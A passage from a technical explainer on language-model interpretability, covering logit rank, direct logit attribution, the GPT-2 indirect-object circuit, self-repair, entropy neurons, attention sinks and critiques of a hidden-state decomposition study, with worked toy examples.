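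Yang and colleagues hypothesize that language has such a high rank, but say this is hard to prove because nobody has access to the true probabilities. Their evidence comes from recurrent networks, an older architecture. A network of width 400 with a vocabulary of 10,000 had a measured rank of 400, as the theory predicts. They then built a network that averages the probabilities from several softmaxes, which isn't subject to the limit. Its rank was 9,981, and it predicted text better, with a perplexity of 54.4 against 57.3 for a standard network of similar size (lower is better). Averaging didn't help when they predicted single characters, where the vocabulary is small enough that the rank is no constraint. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit on what models can express in practice.

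Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does more damage during training. For each prediction, training computes how much every logit should rise or fall, then converts that correction into a change in the hidden state, which has far fewer dimensions. In five model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, they found that this step removed 95 to 99 percent of the correction's size. They also trained two-billion-parameter models that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to match what the model with rank 32 achieved after 11 billion. A model can therefore fail to learn predictions that its output layer can express.

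A model's width caps the rank of its logits for a single next token by construction, but not for longer continuations. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied the longer continuations in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. For OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models, they built tables of logits with one row per prompt and one column for each combination of a continuation and a token that might follow it. They used up to about 10,000 prompts and as many continuations. Each table can be written as a sum of independent patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, and the strength of the i-th pattern fell roughly as 1/i^α, with α usually slightly above 1/2.

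If α is above 1/2, a fixed number of patterns reproduces the table to a given accuracy however large the table grows, whereas below 1/2 the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b but 0.374 for a smaller, untrained OLMo model, so the regularity comes from training and not from the architecture alone. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), defines the approximation by its average error per logit and reports experimental support in OLMo2-1b.

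Low approximate rank does not reduce the number of directions needed for a particular choice. For example, the ten digits can have nine independent row differences even in a model whose logits are approximately low in rank over many texts. Low approximate rank describes an average over many prompts and continuations, and an approximation with a small average error can still reverse the order of two closely matched candidates.

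### Answers with several spellings

So far, each answer has been a single token. But a model can begin the answer to our question about France with "Paris", with " Paris" (the same word with a space in front) or with "paris", and each of these can be a separate token with its own row. The probability that the model names Paris is then the sum over all of them. If S is the set of tokens for Paris and T the set for Rome, the log-odds between the two answers are

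log-odds = log Σ_S exp(w_i · h) − log Σ_T exp(w_j · h)

where h stands for the normalized state and Σ_S means the sum over the tokens in S. With one token in each set, the logarithms cancel the exponentials and leave the ordinary margin. With more, the log-odds are no longer linear in h.

To find the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest, we take the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the first term is

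Σ_S exp(w_i · h) w_i / Σ_S exp(w_i · h)

Each row is multiplied by its token's share of the set's total probability, which we can write as p(i | S). The gradient of the log-odds is therefore

gradient = Σ_S p(i | S) w_i − Σ_T p(j | T) w_j

This is the difference between two average rows, each weighted by the model's current probabilities. The weights depend on h, so the direction changes from one state to another. (An edit made before RMSNorm needs the same corrections for the gain and the state's length as in the two-token case.)

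The gradient can point in nearly opposite directions at two states. Suppose Paris has two tokens, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and Rome has one, with row (1.2, 1.2). At h = (2, 0), the first Paris token accounts for 98 percent of the probability of Paris, and the gradient is about (0.76, −1.16). At h = (0, 2), the gradient is about (−1.16, 0.76). A small increase in the first coordinate therefore makes Paris more likely in the first state and less likely in the second.

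At h = (1, 1), the two Paris tokens have logits of 2 each and Rome has 2.4, so greedy decoding picks "Rome". But if these are the only three tokens, the two spellings of Paris have a combined probability of 57 percent, so sampling gives Paris more often. A researcher who measured only the margin between "Rome" and one spelling of Paris would wrongly conclude that Rome was the more likely answer.

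Adding up the probabilities of each answer's spellings can change which answer is ahead only if the two answers' most likely spellings have similar logits. The logarithm of a sum of n exponentials is at least the largest exponent and exceeds it by at most log n. If each answer has three spellings, the log-odds between the answers therefore differ from the gap between their top spellings' logits by at most log 3, or about 1.1. When that gap is larger than 1.1, the answer with the most likely spelling is still ahead after the spellings are added up.

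A word can also be split into tokens in more than one way. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) counts 52 ways to split "Tokens" using Llama 2's vocabulary, although the standard split has most of the probability. A word's exact probability is the sum over all its splits, and those with more than one token depend on hidden states that the model computes later. For common words, leaving out the multi-token splits probably makes little difference.

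### When one direction is enough

A single direction exactly determines which of two tokens is more likely, even if the model has thousands of other tokens to choose from. It is also a good approximation for two answers with several spellings, as long as the same spelling dominates for each answer, and for a four-option question where two options are much more likely than the others.

A single direction is the wrong description when any of several tokens could be the answer, as with the ten digits. It is also wrong for the probability that the model writes "Paris" rather than any other token. In that case, T contains the rest of the vocabulary, and the gradient is the row for "Paris" minus the weighted average of all the other rows. The direction therefore changes if the most likely alternative is "Lyon" after one prompt and "located" after another.

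This problem can arise even when a question has only two answers, because each answer may cover several tokens. Suppose we want to know whether a model will answer a sum with an odd or an even digit. There are five tokens for odd digits and five for even digits. After "3 + 4 =", "7" has most of the odd digits' probability, and the relevant direction is close to the row for "7" minus a weighted average of the even digits' rows. After "2 + 3 =", the direction is close to the row for "5" minus an average of the even digits' rows with different weights. A direction that separates odd from even on sums with one result may therefore fail on sums with another.

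## Dividing the answer score among the model's components

The last hidden state is the sum of an embedding and everything the layers added to it. Its dot product with the readout direction is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the final position. Researchers call the calculation of these terms direct logit attribution. It shows how much each component raised or lowered a score such as GPT-2 small's margin of 2.74 for "Mary" over "John".

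### From one margin to many scores

Each attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and the module adds up their outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its last hidden state is the sum of an embedding, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and some constant biases. Call these terms c₁, c₂ and so on. We run the model on a prompt and save every term, along with the scale that the final normalization divides by. We then take each term's dot product with the readout direction v and divide by that scale. With RMSNorm, this gives

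score of component i = v · cᵢ / RMS(h_L)

The scores add up to the margin because we divide every term by the same number. (With LayerNorm, we use the centred direction and σ, and the constant β gets an entry of its own.)

Suppose the toy model's last hidden state, (2, 1, −1), is the sum of four components. As before, v is (0.5, −0.5, 0), all gains are 1, and RMS(h) is √2.

| Component | What it adds | Dot product with v | Score |
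|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.354 |
| Head A | (3, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.061 |
| Head B | (−1, 0, 3) | −0.5 | −0.354 |
| MLP | (0, 0, −4) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | (2, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.354 |

Head A pushes the answer toward "Paris", the embedding and Head B push it toward "Rome", and the MLP adds a long vector that doesn't affect the score. The scale √2 depends on all four components together, but the method treats it as a constant. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to small models trained on a copying task, calls this a "fixed-scale approximation".

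We can split the scores further. A head computes a weight, called its attention, for each position up to the current one, and outputs a weighted sum of information from those positions. If we also treat these weights as constants, each position gets its own share of the head's score. An MLP's output is likewise a sum over its neurons. Nguyễn (2024), in *Logit Prisms*, did this for Gemma-2b on "The capital city of France is". The attention module in layer 15 favored "Paris" over other capitals more clearly than any other component, and most of that preference came from one head's attention to "France". On "7+2=", one MLP layer gave "9" a much higher score than any other digit, but none of its neurons did so alone. One neuron separated odd digits from even ones, another raised "7", and a third lowered it.

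The same study shows why it helps to compare two tokens' logits instead of attributing a single logit. The embedding made a large positive contribution to the logits of the candidate capitals, and the first attention layer made an equally large negative one. Nguyễn suspects this is because Gemma uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each input token starts out predicting itself. Subtracting one capital's logit from another's removes any part of these contributions that is the same for all the capitals.

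### The heads that write "Mary"

The sentences about John and Mary come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification. Using 15 templates and random names, places and objects, they generated 100,000 prompts. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them, with an average margin of 3.56 and an average probability of 49 percent. (A later run, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent, probably because it counts an answer such as "the" as an error.)

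To find the heads that affect the margin directly, the team used path patching. They ran the model on a prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. They let this change reach the logits only along routes that bypass all other heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had large positive effects, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had large negative effects.

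The three positive heads, which Wang and colleagues call Name Movers, gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.59. The attention they gave a name had a correlation above 0.81 with the projection of their output on that name's readout row. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed the hidden state at a name's position through each head's output weights and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The two negative heads passed the same test with the sign reversed, so they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

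They then worked backward to the heads that determine where the Name Movers attend. The full circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, and four others, the S-Inhibition heads, carry this information to the last position and steer the Name Movers away from "John". When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages over prompts with unrelated names, the model kept 87 percent of its margin. They also used the circuit to design prompts that cause errors. When an extra sentence repeats "Mary" as well, GPT-2 small scores the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeats "John".

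The account is still incomplete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that made the two margins differ by up to 3.09 logits. A simpler circuit, which left out the negative heads and some others, also preserved the margin about as well as the full circuit, so a high percentage on that test is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

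To look inside the heads, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) later used singular value decomposition in *Beyond Components*. This method rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple maps that each read one direction and write one direction. They gave each of these maps in GPT-2 small an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to reproduce the model's predictions with as few maps as possible. On the John-and-Mary task, about 9 percent of the maps gave the same answer as the full model on 77 percent of prompts, and accuracy fell from 79 to 70 percent.

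Head 9.6 combines several functions. One of its directions responds almost only to the first token of the text. Another separates names (average value 3.52) from action words such as "gave" (−4.44). A third picks out names and responds more strongly to their first mention. These labels are based on which tokens activate each direction, and Ahmad and colleagues say they have not established what each direction causes. If the labels are right, a single score for head 9.6 combines the results of several computations. The score also leaves out the computation that determines where the head attends, because that computation writes nothing to the residual stream.

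### Components that act through later ones

The heads that detect the second "John" get a score of exactly zero because they write at the position of that "John", so their output is not a term in the sum at the last position. Yet the model depends on them. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that gave a different signal about where the first "John" stood, the margin fell by at least 88 percent as much as when they altered the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

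The S-Inhibition heads write to the last position, but they work mainly by changing what the Name Movers attend to. Part of what they write is the position of the first "John", which later heads then avoid. So by layer 8 the hidden state holds information that helps the model choose "Mary", but later heads still have to turn it into a vector along the readout direction. This counts against the depth claim, at least for this task.

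The same gap appears in a much larger model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect on the logits, which doesn't pass through other components, with its total effect, which also includes how later layers respond. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

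### Self-repair

A head's direct contribution can also overstate the effect of removing it. Removing a head that adds 2 logits to the margin may lower the margin by less than 2 logits, even if the removal also disrupts later heads that use its output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the margin fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the name, an effect researchers call self-repair.

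Wang and colleagues guessed that this self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer contributing more. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit and lowered it less when there was less to counteract.

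Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the difference, 0.3, as self-repair. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair when averaged over a million tokens, but the amount varied too much from token to token to fit a simple rule. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the prediction.

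Self-repair makes it hard to test the scores by removing components. A head with a high score and a small removal effect may have contributed strongly to the answer on the original prompt, with another head compensating only after the removal. Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the hidden state that the Name Movers read, and the backup heads then began to move names as well. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the Name Movers normally act on it first.

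### Writing and erasing

A score can also be high because a later component will cancel most of it. Suppose one head adds 2 logits to the margin, and a later layer reads the head's output and adds −1.8. Attribution lists both as major contributors, although together they add only 0.2 logits.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model with 512 dimensions in which later heads erase an earlier head's output. The researchers tracked how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream after every layer. The output of one first-layer head stayed there until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote vectors pointing the opposite way and together removed a median of 90.7 percent of it. When the researchers hid this output from the six heads, 91 percent of it survived the third layer, compared with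 12 percent normally. The six heads were therefore responding to the output rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

The attribution scores showed the same pattern. For the margin between the model's top two predictions, the first head's score and the erasing heads' scores correlated at −0.70. The erasing heads canceled about 61 percent of the first head's contribution on average.

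The team then picked tokens that the first head's output favored and wrote prompts to match. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. Attribution assigned much of this preference to the first head. But when the researchers replaced that head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its score hardly changed, so it couldn't have been using the cupboard sentence to favor "bottom". The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the other high-scoring heads they tested. This is one head in a small model, chosen as an extreme case. However, the MLP layers in the Chinchilla model also cancel part of what earlier layers write.

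Erasure can also look like self-repair. In the example with 2 and −1.8, removing the first head leaves the later layer nothing to cancel, so the margin falls by 0.2 instead of 2, even though no backup has taken over. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in the last MLP layer to small sets of neurons that erase in this way, and the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

### What the fixed scale hides

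Removing a component also changes the length of the hidden state, and with it the scale. In the toy model, Head B has a score of −0.354, so we would expect the margin to rise from 0.354 to 0.707 without it. Removing its output does double v · h, from 0.5 to 1. But Head B was also canceling most of the MLP's −4 in the third coordinate, so RMS(h) rises from 1.41 to 2.94 and the margin falls slightly, to 0.340. The MLP has a score of zero, yet removing it lowers the margin to 0.231. (Some neurons in real models work almost entirely through the scale, and attribution misses them for the same reason.)

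Rushing and Nanda give the general formula. If S is the scale before the removal and S′ the scale after it, and no other component reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's score

In real models, S′ is usually smaller than S, because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the hidden state. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with its output from other text lowered the scale 91 percent of the time. A smaller scale amplifies all the remaining contributions, which partly makes up for the loss even if no later component responds. A rough estimate is that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

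Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the resulting error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For every head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 texts, they compared the head's attribution score for the correct token with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the last hidden state and recomputed the scale. The two differed by an average of 49 percent of the typical effect. The difference was zero after they retrained the model to divide by a constant instead of the actual scale. A control model with the same amount of retraining but ordinary normalization had an error of 58 percent.

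These errors are for single logits, and the errors for margins should often be smaller. In the milk sentence, ignoring the bias, a 2 percent fall in the scale would raise the "Mary" logit of 18.09 by about 0.36, but the margin of 2.74 by only about 0.05.

### A bookkeeping of direct effects

Defenders of attribution can reply that most of these cases involve questions it was never meant to answer. McGrath and colleagues show that replacing one component's output with zeros, while holding the scale and every other component fixed, changes a logit by exactly that component's score. The scores are correct under this definition of a direct effect. The writing head added to the margin, the erasing heads subtracted from it, and the total is right. Baroni and colleagues get a different answer because they let the scale change, so their 49 percent measures the gap between two definitions of a direct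 effect.

Some evidence also suggests that the choice of method often matters little. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) looked at how the model picks a number larger than the one in the prompt. The study first projected the outputs of individual neurons on the readout rows, then repeated the analysis with path patching. The results differed only in magnitude. But these neurons were in the second-to-last MLP layer, so few later components could erase their output or compensate for its loss.

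I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but

 it leaves open what we should compare a component with. A score implicitly compares it with a component that writes nothing, so a contribution that is the same on every prompt counts in full. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much this can matter. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values barely changed from one question to the next. The margin depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about Paris.

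Comparing scores across prompts with different right answers helps separate the two cases. Janiak and colleagues recommend doing this along with interventions. On the John-and-Mary task, averaging over prompts in which the names swap places removes any constant preference a head has for one name, just as it removed the LayerNorm bias, while a head that copies the right name keeps its score.

Interventions don't always identify a unique set of components either. Yavuz also used questions that require two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the first step's question often made the models prefer the intermediate answer, "France". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, across three models, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons could reverse the preference on its own. Attribution would still give each of those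 neurons one definite score, because the scores follow from the arithmetic of the sum, whether or not the model could have reached the same answer without them.

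## What the rest of the hidden state does

The choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on one direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional hidden state. Most of the remaining space helps separate other pairs of tokens. After the last layer, a vector that changes no logit can affect the output only through the scale that the final normalization divides by. If such a vector is present in an earlier layer, later layers can also turn it into a difference between logits, and attention heads at later positions can copy it. For example, some directions hold a later digit of a number.

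### Directions that barely move any logit

Singular value decomposition of the unembedding gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value. Moving the hidden state one unit along a direction changes the logits, and the singular value is the length of the vector of those changes.

In the toy model with the rows (1, 0.5, 0) for "Paris" and (0.5, 1, 0) for "Rome", moving the hidden state one unit along (0.71, 0.71, 0) raises both logits by 1.06, so the logit vector changes by a length of 1.5. Moving it one unit along (0.71, −0.71, 0) raises "Paris" by 0.35 and lowers "Rome" by the same amount, a change of length 0.5. Moving it along the third coordinate changes neither logit. The singular values are therefore 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the direction with the largest one has no effect on the choice between "Paris" and "Rome" because it raises both logits equally.

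A direction with a small singular value can't have a large influence on any margin, though a large singular value doesn't guarantee an influence on a given margin. If a direction has singular value s, a step of length L along it changes any single logit by at most sL and any margin by at most √2 · sL. The typical change in a logit is much smaller, because the total change is spread over the whole vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the root mean square change per logit is sL / 224.

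Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. They call the space spanned by the last dozen directions the effective null space (a true null space has singular values of exactly zero). They were surprised that training would leave part of the state with so little influence on the output. Dropout may be a cause, because it encourages redundant storage of information. When they compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest.

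### Neurons that lower confidence

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. A few neurons in GPT-2's last layer have unusually long output vectors that hardly change the logits. Katz and Belinkov first noticed these neurons and guessed that they add a constant bias. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because increasing their activation changed the entropy of the model's prediction more than increasing other neurons' activation did.

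Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the vocabulary. It is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, where p is a token's probability. In the earlier toy example with "Paris", "Lyon" and "located", it was 0.35 at temperature 1 and 0.76 at temperature 2.

A neuron can raise the entropy without favoring any token by making the hidden state longer. The final normalization then divides by a larger scale, which has the same effect as a higher temperature if there is no bias. A vector added at right angles to the hidden state must be 1.73 times as long as the state to double the scale, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2.

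Stolfo and colleagues looked for last-layer neurons whose output vectors were long and had nearly the same cosine similarity with every readout row. Such a vector adds roughly the same amount to every logit (after adjusting for the length of the rows), and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps a long output vector probably does something useful. They found six of these neurons in GPT-2 small, all of which write almost entirely into the effective null space.

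To test whether these neurons act through the scale, the team replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They then repeated the test with the scale held at its original value, using the same 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the scale fixed removed a large part of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss, and most of it for some of them, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

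About 80 percent of these neurons' effect went through the normalization scale in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent did in Pythia and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect came from changing the logits directly. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm without a bias, so in that model the neurons' effect through the scale cannot change which token is most likely.

One of the six neurons, 11.2378 in GPT-2 small, acts as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents much larger losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, a web page contained "Mesotheraphy", a misspelling of "Mesotherapy". After "Mes", GPT-2 confidently predicted "otherapy", and the neuron's high activation reduced the resulting loss.

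The neuron also responds to repetition. When the researchers gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again, the model became much more confident the second time. They then capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, and the entropy fell by up to a further 70 percent. The neuron's response comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text by looking up what followed last time. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the first token instead, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level on the first pass. Because of this link, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons regulate how readily a model copies from its context.

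Models can also adjust their confidence through the logits. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When two names are equally common, this doesn't change the margin between their logits. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

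### Later tests of the mechanism

If entropy neurons work by changing the scale, they should stop working in a model that divides by a constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this by retraining GPT-2 medium to divide by a constant. In the original model, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages raised the loss. In the constant-divisor model, it had no effect. A control model retrained with ordinary normalization also showed a weaker effect than the original, so retraining explains part of the drop.

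The model without normalization was overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.034, compared with probably 0.019 for the original. (The printed figure is 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the loss of entropy neurons alone can't explain such a large increase.

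*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared newer models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both versions, and the ratio used to identify them generally changed by less than 1 percent. If this training changes a model's confidence, it probably doesn't do so by changing these neurons' output vectors, although it could still change how strongly they fire.

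*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find directions near the null space of the unembedding. Removing some of these directions changed the output entropy far more than removing random directions did, apparently through RMSNorm, but removing others had almost no effect. A direction near the null space therefore doesn't necessarily regulate confidence.

### A place to send unused attention

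Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found another use for weakly read directions in Llama 2. The study calls the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" because, like dark matter, they are hard to see directly. They make up 256 of the 5,120 dimensions in the 13-billion-parameter model. When Cancedda filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the dark directions through, which suggests that they carry more than noise.

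An attention head's weights across positions must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to copy. Models often put the surplus weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 creates this sink by adding a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely in dark, or weakly read, directions. These directions suit the purpose because what heads copy from the sink should disturb the next prediction as little as possible. In the last few layers, other components erase the vector and replace it with the model's prediction for the second token.

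A swap experiment helped separate the sink from other possible uses. Cancedda replaced the filtered part of each hidden state with the same part from another text at the same position, instead of deleting it. The first token was identical in all the texts, so its state did not change. Letting the last 5 percent through now brought no sudden improvement, but filtering only the first token's state brought it back. The dark part of the other states seems to have held little about the particular text that the model needed. Cancedda had initially thought that models might keep long-range information there, where it would not interfere with predicting the next token.

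When its dark signals were filtered out after layer 3, the model responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska with strings of letters and fragments. When a filter removed other directions but kept the dark ones, the model could still write a coherent paragraph about grizzlies. Cancedda also applied this second kind of filter after layer 12. Removing 25 percent of all directions there raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, which means that the probability of the right token fell by about 24 percent on average (geometric mean).

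The first token can act as an attention sink without a very long vector. In GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's hidden state grows from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. In the version that Baroni and colleagues retrained without normalization, the length stays between 300 and 500, but the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention falls only from 55 to 45 percent.

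The sink is at the first position, so it affects the answer indirectly. It gives attention heads at the position being predicted a harmless place to direct attention, rather than storing a second copy of the answer.

### Dividing the state around the predicted token

Both entropy neurons and attention sinks involve directions that the unembedding barely responds to. Guda took a broader approach in the preprint on eighteen models mentioned earlier, dividing every hidden state into four parts at right angles to each other:

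h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F

P is the hidden state's projection onto the row of the token the model will predict. To find D, Guda subtracts P from the hidden states of many prompts at one layer and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The leading directions form D. Guda then subtracts D as well and repeats the analysis to find S. The remainder, F, has more than 99 percent of the dimensions.

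Guda calls P, D and S together the "prediction interface" and describes D and S as closer to the prediction than F. This order comes from how much the prompts vary along each direction, so D isn't necessarily more closely aligned with the unembedding than F. Guda also leaves open whether D and S align with the unembedding rows of competing tokens.

D and S effectively span a small number of directions, as measured by the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the variances along each direction. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, while two with variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. On 224 prompts with one-word answers, such as "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?", the ratio averaged 4.0 for D and 10.5 for S across ten instruction-tuned models. Neither ratio rose with model width, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192.

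Guda attributes this to the linear readout, which stays narrow while the rest of the model grows. However, the 224 prompts are 16 rewordings of each of 14 questions, so they vary little in content. On 96 story openings, the average for D rose to 13.6. F's participation ratio, between 33 and 65 on the one-word questions, did not grow with width either. Because the lack of growth holds for the whole hidden state, it is weak evidence for an explanation based on the readout.

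### Is 84 degrees a large angle?

Guda also measured the angle between the predicted token's row and the main axes along which hidden states vary. The angle averaged 83.8° across all layers on the one-word questions, 86.7° on the story openings and 85.8° on a mixed set that included code and several languages. Guda concludes that models keep most of this variation away from the readout, so that it doesn't disturb the prediction.

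Chance alone produces large angles. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/64 along a given axis, which corresponds to an angle of about 89°. Its angle with a k-dimensional subspace is smaller, because its projection onto the subspace combines k such components. The cosine is then about √(k / 4,096), which gives an angle of about 87° for 12 dimensions.

Guda reports a "mean principal angle" to "the principal variance axes", which could mean an average over single axes or the angle with the subspace they span. If it is an average, all three values are below the 89° expected by chance, so the row lies closer to the axes than a random vector would. If it is the angle with the subspace, the comparison with chance depends on the number of dimensions. In a model of width 4,096, 86.7° would exceed the angle expected by chance only if the subspace had more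 than about 14 dimensions, and 83.8° only if it had more than about 48.

The angle also shrinks toward the last layer, where the model uses the row and separation would matter most. It falls to about 73° on the one-word questions and to 81° or 82° on the other two sets. At 73°, about 9 percent of the row's squared length lies along the measured axes, far more than the 0.3 percent a random vector would have in a 12-dimensional subspace.

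Even if an answer's row were at a right angle to the direction in which the hidden states vary, that variation could still affect the choice between two answers, because the choice depends on the difference between their rows. Suppose the rows are (10, 1) for "Yes" and (10, −1) for "No", and the hidden states are (3, 1) for some prompts and (3, −1) for others. The states vary only along the second coordinate, and the row for "Yes" is 84° away from it. But the difference between the rows is (0, 2), which points along the second coordinate, so all of the variation affects the answer.

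The same example raises a problem for D. The first state predicts "Yes" and the second "No". Subtracting each state's projection onto its own winning row leaves about (−0.07, 0.69) and (−0.07, −0.69). These differ only in the second coordinate, so D is exactly the readout direction between the two answers. In real models, D could likewise contain much of what separates the leading candidates.

### Scrambling each part

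Guda's experiments test what happens when one part of the state is wrong. About 70 percent of the way through the layers of ten instruction-tuned models, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within D, S or another subspace at every generated token. The rotation changes the direction of the state's component in that subspace but not its length. Each model continued 80 story openings, with and without the rotation.

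With D scrambled, the text first differed from the original at token 1.17 on average, counting the first generated token as zero, and 64 percent of the continuations changed at once. With S scrambled, the average was 5.63. A further test scrambled the leading directions of F, with an average of 6.52. (All three averages leave out continuations that never changed.) The type of change also differed:

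| Scrambled part | Dimensions | Essentially the same response | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.7% | 42.3% |
| S | 16 | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Leading part of F | 33 to 51 | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| Random subspace | 12 | 67.2% | 1.5% |

A "different kind of response" might give writing advice when the original continued the story. Most of the other changed continuations were coherent and differed only in content.

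Guda reads the order as evidence that the state separates directions for the immediate output from directions for later output. The size of the change to the hidden state could also explain much of the order. A random rotation moves a component by about 1.4 times its length, so scrambling a long component changes the state more than scrambling a short one. D contains the directions that vary most between prompts, whereas a random 12-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional state holds on average only 0.3 percent of its squared length, so the random control matches D in number of dimensions but not in how much it changes the state. Guda also did not repeat the analysis with the runner-up's row or a random direction in place of the winner's row, so we can't tell whether the order has anything to do with the predicted token.

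The experiment shows that a model can change its answer even when the edit leaves the component along the winning token's row unchanged at the edited layer. We would expect this from the margin formula if D contains directions that favor the winner's rivals. The result would count against the storage claim only if D's effect came from outside the readout direction.

Another of Guda's results may follow from the construction. Within F, prompts from the same group, such as rewordings of one question, were usually less similar to each other than prompts from different groups. Guda suggests that F compensates for differences in D and S, so that rewordings still lead to the same answer. But if D and S capture everything that separates one group's average from another's, what remains of each prompt is its deviation from a common average, and these deviations add up to zero within each group. In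 a group of two, they point in opposite directions. In a group of n with deviations of equal length, the average cosine between them is −1 / (n − 1), so the effect should be stronger in smaller groups. The three prompt sets had groups of 16, 8 and 4, and the average size of the effect in the leading part of F was 0.15, 0.25 and 0.44. Guda attributes the increase to the variety of the prompts, which also rose as the groups got smaller.

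### What happens when the remainder is wrong

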